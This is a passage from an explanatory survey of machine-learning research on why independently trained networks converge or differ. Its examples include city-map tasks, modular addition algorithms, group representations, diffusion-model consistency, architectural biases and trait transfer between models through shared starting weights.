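cost of separate solutions − cost of shared route ≥ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ − *d*²,

where *s*ᵢ is the amount by which the shared representation lowers the degree of task *i*. With four hidden bits, *d*² is 16. If each task saves 3, five tasks save 15 and the formula guarantees nothing. Six tasks save 18, and the shared route is then certain to be cheaper.

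The multitask explanation requires a learner that prefers simple functions, as well as several tasks. Showing that the shared representation matches the true hidden bits requires further assumptions about the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues find that the result depends on the architecture.

A more recent experiment suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the world. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to calculate properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. One property is the number of descents, or places where a number is followed by a smaller one. For example, the permutation 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

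Pairs of networks trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.14 when the two properties were directly related mathematically and 0.09 when they were not. When each network was trained on four properties, with none in common, the average was between 0.27 and 0.36, and it did not rise consistently with the number of related properties. Similarity increased with the number of tasks, as in Park's study, but remained far below 0.85.

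One plausible reason is that the input contains the whole permutation. A network can count descents without building up hidden knowledge, but it can work out a city's position only by combining many answers. Meng and colleagues also kept the total amount of training fixed, so networks with four tasks had less practice on each, and they note that this affects how well the networks learn the tasks.

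### Adding 100 cities

Two networks may have similar maps and still respond differently to new information. Park tested this on a network trained on all seven tasks, whose strongest directions already looked like a map of the world. Park added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Park then fine-tuned the network on 100,000 rows of one task that mentioned Atlantis, along with some of the original data and a few hundred rows of every task to maintain its performance.

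If the network used one map for everything, learning Atlantis's location from one task should let it perform all the others. Fine-tuning on angles improved it on every task, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only in distance questions.

Park then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each network to match, on every task, the better result from fine-tuning on either of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance fell short of this. A probe fitted to ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when fine-tuning included distance as when it did not. Park describes the new cities as being in a "disconnected corner" of the representation.

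A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as the other cities, so the location did not cause the problem. A network with about four times as many weights had the same difficulty with distance. Tasks whose single-task networks resembled each other also tended to help each other in fine-tuning, though Park stresses that this is only a correlation. Only the distance task in this set caused such harm, so it is hard to tell which of its properties is responsible.

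As with the Othello networks, comparing networks only on familiar inputs could miss this difference. A network fine-tuned on the angle and compass tasks and one fine-tuned on the distance and perimeter tasks start from the same map of the original cities, but only the first places Atlantis on it.

### Exploring a grid and finding the shortest path

The networks in Park's single-task experiments differed in how they arranged the cities. Networks can also differ in how they calculate a position. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three GPT-2 small networks on 4-by-4 grids of places. The places had new random names in every example, so a network had to work out the layout from the moves in its input.

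The exploring network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The planning network received a walk that visited every place once, then had to produce a shortest path between two places. The third network started as a copy of the planning network and continued training with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as its input.

To find out how each network kept track of position, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations for the earlier direction words (north, south, east and west) at one layer at a time. When the exploring network had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps, erasing the directions in early layers reduced its accuracy to almost zero, but erasing them at the eighth layer or later made no difference. By then the network had apparently turned the directions into a position, and a linear probe could read the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The two planning networks' accuracy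 recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, which suggests that they continued to use the list of directions throughout.

The third network gave correct paths more than 97 percent of the time for walks of 10 to 50 steps, and it did much better on larger grids than the original planning network. But it depended on the directions in the same way. Like Park's fine-tuned networks, it learned the new task without reorganizing what it already had.

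These results loosely fit the multitask explanation. Continuing a random walk requires the network to know what lies in any direction from any place, while planning from a fixed kind of walk allows shortcuts. The planning network represented places in mirrored positions almost identically, perhaps because its training walks were symmetrical.

However, the experiment changed several things at once. The exploring network learned to predict every step of its input, while the planning networks were scored only on the final path. Input length and the amount of training also differed, and the erasure test used different tasks for the two kinds of network. The study does not report repeats with other seeds, so it cannot show how often the same training data would lead to the same method.

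### Different descriptions of the same scene

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and varied how they presented the world to the networks. They used five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a block that a robot pushes. In each, a network called a predictor received an action and a description of the current image, and had to predict the description of the next image.

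The descriptions came from vision networks that had been trained on other images and whose weights stayed fixed. Three of the designs (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) are transformers, and the fourth, ResNet, is an older convolutional design. Li and colleagues measured how much each predictor's nearest neighbours overlapped with those of a reference predictor, which was trained on descriptions from a small DINOv2 network.

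Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to the reference in most environments, but the one that used ResNet did not. The vision networks were already somewhat alike, but this does not fully explain the predictors' final similarity, because the predictors usually began less alike than the descriptions they received and then became more similar. Training longer, for up to 50 passes, sometimes raised the similarity and sometimes lowered it.

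Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small connecting networks. A DINOv2 front joined to a SigLIP back succeeded in 90 percent of planning tests in the maze and 62 percent in an environment with a wall. For an MAE front joined to a DINOv2 back, the rates were 74 percent in the maze and 2 percent with the wall. Success in one environment does not guarantee that two predictors hold interchangeable information in another.

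The convergence is weaker evidence about the hidden world than Park's, because all the predictors had the same task and learned from the same environments, apparently from the same recorded episodes. Consecutive images in an episode also look alike, so two predictors may both represent them as neighbours without having learned how the objects move. The ResNet predictor planned worst in most of the environments, so its low similarity could come from poor performance as much as from its convolutional design.

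A simulator would make it easy to add a control like the Othello variants. The experimenter could change the physics without changing how the scenes look, for instance by letting a pushed block keep sliding after contact, and then compare predictors trained on the two versions.

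## Agreement caused by the learner

Models trained on separate samples of accurate data can agree because they learn in similar ways. This sometimes leads them to the true rule, as with the transformers that learned ridge regression, but it can also lead them to the same incomplete rule, as with the networks that saw too few strings to learn a whole grammar. The learner can also determine how a network reaches its answers, even when they are all correct.

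### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition starts again from 0 when the total reaches a fixed number *n*, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with *n* = 59, which gives only 3,481 possible questions. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, with the number *a* at an angle of 360° × *ka*/*n*. The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency, and *k* = 1 gives an ordinary clock face.

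Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add with such a circle. The Clock method adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and doubles its angle. The midpoint lies either at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and doubling gives the same result in both cases.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint's direction, doubled | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
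|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 30° | 15°, giving 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 30° | 195°, giving 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 300° and 120° | 60° | None | 0 |

The Pizza method fails in the last row because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint has no direction. The scores that the two methods give to each possible answer *c* show the same weakness. With *w* = 360° × *k*/*n*, they are

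Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza score is nearly the same for every possible answer when the two numbers are almost opposite on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

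The architecture influenced which method a network learned. The Clock method multiplies numbers, which attention can do, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units calculate easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where the network gives both inputs equal weight, to 1, where it learns the weights. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza method, and those with strong attention the Clock method. In wider networks, the shift from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher attention strength.

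All the networks in this comparison answered every validation question correctly, so a Clock network and a Pizza network would have agreed on all of them. Their probabilities would have differed, because a Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Circles are also less common than these examples suggest. Among the successful transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers met their strict criterion for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

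### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes that the Clock and Pizza networks use different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the observation that the input to a first-layer unit is approximately

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*),

where *φ* and *ψ* are fixed shifts learned by the unit. If every unit has *φ* = *ψ*, the layer depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. This sum is twice their midpoint, so the layer has the geometry of the Pizza method. If the shifts are independent, the layer keeps the two angles separate, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

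Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in a group of first-layer units with the same frequency, as expected for the Pizza geometry. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts had nearly the same distribution whether attention was fixed or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus, so the architecture affected the geometry.

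The original study relied mainly on the networks' outputs and how they responded to small changes in the inputs, while the correction examines an early layer. Two networks can have the same geometry in that layer and differ in later ones. Whether they use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed a description of the algorithm is used.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both methods. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the range of likely answers, and a few frequencies together single out the correct one. Because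 59 is prime, the network can't use exact remainders, so it uses groups of numbers that are close together on each circle.

### Which features recur across seeds

Two networks can share this general algorithm and still use different frequencies. Over all 59 numbers, the coordinates on a circle with frequency 3 are uncorrelated with those on a circle with frequency 17. If one network used only the first circle and another used only the second, they would give identical answers, but the CKA of their number representations would be 0. With *n* = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies. If each network used three random frequencies with equal weight, their average CKA would be 3/29, or about 0.10. A low similarity score therefore does not show that the networks learned different rules.

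The architecture affects how much the learned frequencies vary between seeds. McCracken and colleagues report that a network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number can learn all 29 frequencies. Adding layers or trainable number representations reduces the number learned to a few. The seed should then matter more, because different networks can learn different frequencies.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this kind of choice in a wider family of tasks, based on groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the reorderings of five objects, in which doing one operation after another always has the same result as a single operation in the set. It also includes an operation that changes nothing and a reverse for every operation. Mathematicians can assign each operation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for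 the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations, and each frequency gives a different assignment.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks combined operations by multiplying such matrices but differed in which assignments they used and how many. They call this weak universality. Strong universality would require the same features in every network.

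In another experiment, 50 networks were trained with different seeds on the reorderings of five objects. Apart from a trivial one, there are six basic ways to assign numbers or matrices to these reorderings. The networks most often learned the one-number assignment, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a particular assignment of 4-by-4 matrices. They learned three others less often and never learned the assignment of 6-by-6 matrices. This suggests a learner bias, because the 6-by-6 assignment also contains enough information to identify every answer. Simplicity explains only part of the pattern, because the networks learned another assignment of 4-by-4 matrices less often.

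Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for reorderings of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. Almost every unit sorted the reorderings into a few sets, for instance by which object they put in a certain position. Such a unit is active only when the combined reordering does not put a particular object in that position. With five objects and five positions, 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any reordering. Every network also had at least two units that distinguished even from odd reorderings. The two studies agree on this feature but disagree on how the networks do most of the calculation.

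A newer proof supports part of the original account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that, under their approximation of training, each unit almost certainly settles on one basic matrix assignment or a closely related pair. For groups in which the order of operations does not matter, such as modular addition, the unit settles on the assignment that is strongest in its starting weights. Random starting weights make every nontrivial assignment equally likely.

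The proof assumes a two-layer network that squares its inputs and trains on every possible question, so it doesn't settle what Stander and colleagues' networks do. But it shows that networks can differ without any sampling quirks or errors in the data. An experiment that crosses seeds with training sets could test whether the starting weights have a similar effect in ordinary networks. If they do, networks with the same seed should share more frequencies than networks with different seeds, even when they train on separate sets of questions.

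### Agreement on averages and correlations

Some of the agreement between diffusion models trained on separate samples has a simpler explanation in the average image and the covariances between pixels. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained two architectures on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 photographs of faces. All four networks generated similar images from the same noise. The images also resembled those from a linear model that uses only these two statistics.

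If *μ* is the average image, Σ is the table of covariances and σ² is the variance of the noise, the linear model removes noise from an image *x* by calculating

*μ* + Σ(Σ + σ²*I*)⁻¹(*x* − *μ*).

In a direction where the images have variance λ, the linear model keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the difference from the average. With σ² = 1, it keeps 80 percent when λ is 4 and 20 percent when λ is 0.25. If two samples give estimates of 3.9 and 4.1 for the variance of 4, the resulting models keep 79.6 and 80.4 percent, so they hardly differ.

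Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing photographs into two sets with different averages or variances. Networks trained on these sets generated much less similar images. This supports the idea that agreement depends on the shared statistics, but does not show that they account for all of it. In the original experiment, images closer to the linear prediction were more alike across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so closeness to the prediction explains about 6 percent of the variation in how well individual images matched.

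The theory also predicts where networks trained on separate samples should differ. Having a limited sample acts like extra noise, so the average linear model behaves as if σ² had a larger value, κ. In a single denoising step, the variance between samples along a given direction is proportional to

λ/(λ + κ)².

This value is largest when λ = κ. If κ is 1, for example, it is 0.25 for λ = 1 but only 0.16 for λ = 4 or λ = 0.25. Models should therefore disagree most about broad features, such as the outline of a face, at high noise levels and about fine details at low noise levels. In finished images, disagreement about broad features should shrink quickly as the samples grow, while agreement on fine details requires many more photographs.

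The deep networks followed this pattern to some extent. Networks trained on 1,000 photographs or fewer mostly copied their training photographs, so the theory does not apply to them. In one architecture trained on 30,000 photographs, the predicted and measured disagreement for 1,000 noise inputs had a rank correlation of 0.33. The measured disagreement was much larger than predicted, which Wang and colleagues attribute to nonlinear effects.

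A synthetic world would show more clearly why agreement on averages and correlations is weak evidence of agreement on the rules. Suppose that in one world all three digits of a string are random, and in another the third digit is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. In both worlds, each digit is 1 half the time and no two digits are correlated. With enough data, a linear model trained on one world would therefore produce the same outputs as a linear model trained on the other. Wang and colleagues also found that linear models agreed more across separate samples than deep networks did, so learning less about the data can make models agree more.

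### Architectures that favour different grammars

Artificial languages can show which rules an architecture learns easily. In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) built a grammar with six switches. Each switch reverses the order of parts of a phrase, such as a preposition and its noun. The 64 combinations of settings give 64 languages with corresponding sentences, so differences in vocabulary or content cannot explain why a model learns one language better than another.

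White and Cotterell found that recurrent LSTM networks learned the languages about equally well, while transformers did clearly better with some word orders than others. Neither architecture's performance matched how common the word orders are among human languages. An experimenter who tested only transformers might conclude that a word order that all of them learned poorly is hard for any learner, but the LSTM results show that it isn't. The study compared how well the models predicted sentences but did not test whether they made the same mistakes.

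In more recent experiments, the result depended on the learner and the test. In *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) found that models with limited memory or a built-in tendency to parse sentences predicted common human word orders better. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar and colleagues (2025) used a richer type of grammar and tested models on sentences longer than those in training. The models tended to generalize better when the word order was typical of human languages.

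### When a preference for simple rules finds the truth

Huh and colleagues expect a preference for simplicity to help models converge on reality. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which it does so for hidden bits. Their theory, described earlier for networks with several tasks, assumes that the learner prefers low-degree functions, which multiply few bits together.

A network could represent two hidden bits, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each equal to +1 or −1, either directly or as *u*₁ = *z*₁ and *u*₂ = *z*₁*z*₂. Both codes contain the same information, since *z*₂ = *u*₁*u*₂, but they make different tasks simple.

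| Task | Degree with the true bits | Degree with the alternative code |
|---|---|---|
| Report *z*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Report *z*₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Report *z*₁*z*₂ | 2 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that if an experimenter draws tasks uniformly from all possible functions, every code that preserves the information makes the tasks equally simple on average in the long run. A preference for simplicity then gives no reason to choose the true bits. If tasks that are simple in terms of the true bits are more common, the code that makes tasks simplest on average consists of the true bits, possibly reordered or with their signs flipped.

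This result relies on strong assumptions. Every combination of hidden bits must be possible, the observed data must determine the bits exactly, and the number of tasks must grow without limit. The learner must find the solution with the lowest total degree, but real training may stop at another. The proof also requires some tasks of degree 1, though they can be very rare. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the theory holds without them in many cases.

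The architecture affects which functions are simple for the network. If an architecture made *z*₁*z*₂ easier to compute than *z*₂, the network might learn the alternative code. Zhang and colleagues prove that some changes of this kind make the network learn a scrambled version of the hidden bits. All networks with that architecture could then agree on the same wrong variables, even with unlimited accurate data.

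Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of architecture by training networks to fit polynomials. Standard networks fitted the curves within the training range but predicted poorly outside it. Replacing half of their activation functions with ones that return or square their input improved predictions there. In a similar experiment with moving objects, a standard transformer and a modified one both had almost no training error, but the modified one made better predictions for new speeds and sizes.

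### Traits carried by shared starting weights

Models can also share a bias because they started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student also developed a preference for owls if it shared the teacher's base model, but the trait generally did not transfer between different base models.

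A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights *θ*, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount *t*. For a given input, let *J* be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jt*. If the student takes one small training step to imitate these outputs, its weights change by

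*s* = *η J*ᵀ*Jt*,

where *η* is the learning rate. The student's change therefore satisfies

*s* · *t* = *η* ‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights cannot move away from the teacher's change, and they usually move towards it, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If student and teacher start from different weights, they don't share the same *J*, so this guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of the guarantee for a single small step.

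They also showed the effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student learned from images of random noise to imitate the teacher's extra outputs, which did not stand for any digit. It could then recognize more than half of real digits, but only if it had started from the teacher's weights.

The transfer shows that a check for overlapping or suspicious examples can miss a shared cause. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model on each other's outputs are not independent, even if none of the text mentions the trait they share. The transfer does not show that two models trained separately on accurate text would develop the same trait, because the training examples here come from one of the models.

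### Changing the learner

An experimenter can test for learner bias by keeping the world and the samples fixed and changing one part of the learner at a time.

| Change | What it can reveal | What the models still share |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Effects of particular starting weights | The method of choosing the weights, the architecture and the training |
| New scale or method for choosing starting weights | Solutions favoured by the usual starting point | The architecture and the objective |
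| Different strength of attention | A gradual shift between solutions, as in modular addition | Most of the architecture |
| Recurrent network instead of a transformer | Preferences specific to one family | The objective and the amount of data |
| Masked words instead of next words | Solutions favoured by the prediction task | The architecture, if the experimenter can keep it the same |
| Larger sample | Errors due to too little data | Any bias that more data do not remove |

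Comparing architectures reveals only the differences between their biases, so it is most informative to compare architectures that there is reason to think have different biases. Five versions of a transformer may differ in size and details but share attention, similar activation functions and the same training method, so their agreement could still come from a bias they all share.

Very different architectures may still share a bias, because most networks learn by small adjustments to their weights and many favour simple functions. The experimenter therefore also needs a world where the expected bias and the true rule give different answers. The two worlds of three-digit strings provide this test for learners that rely on averages and correlations. If several kinds of network correctly predict the third digit in the world with a rule and give 0 and 1 equal probabilities in the random world,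 a preference for averages and correlations cannot explain their agreement.
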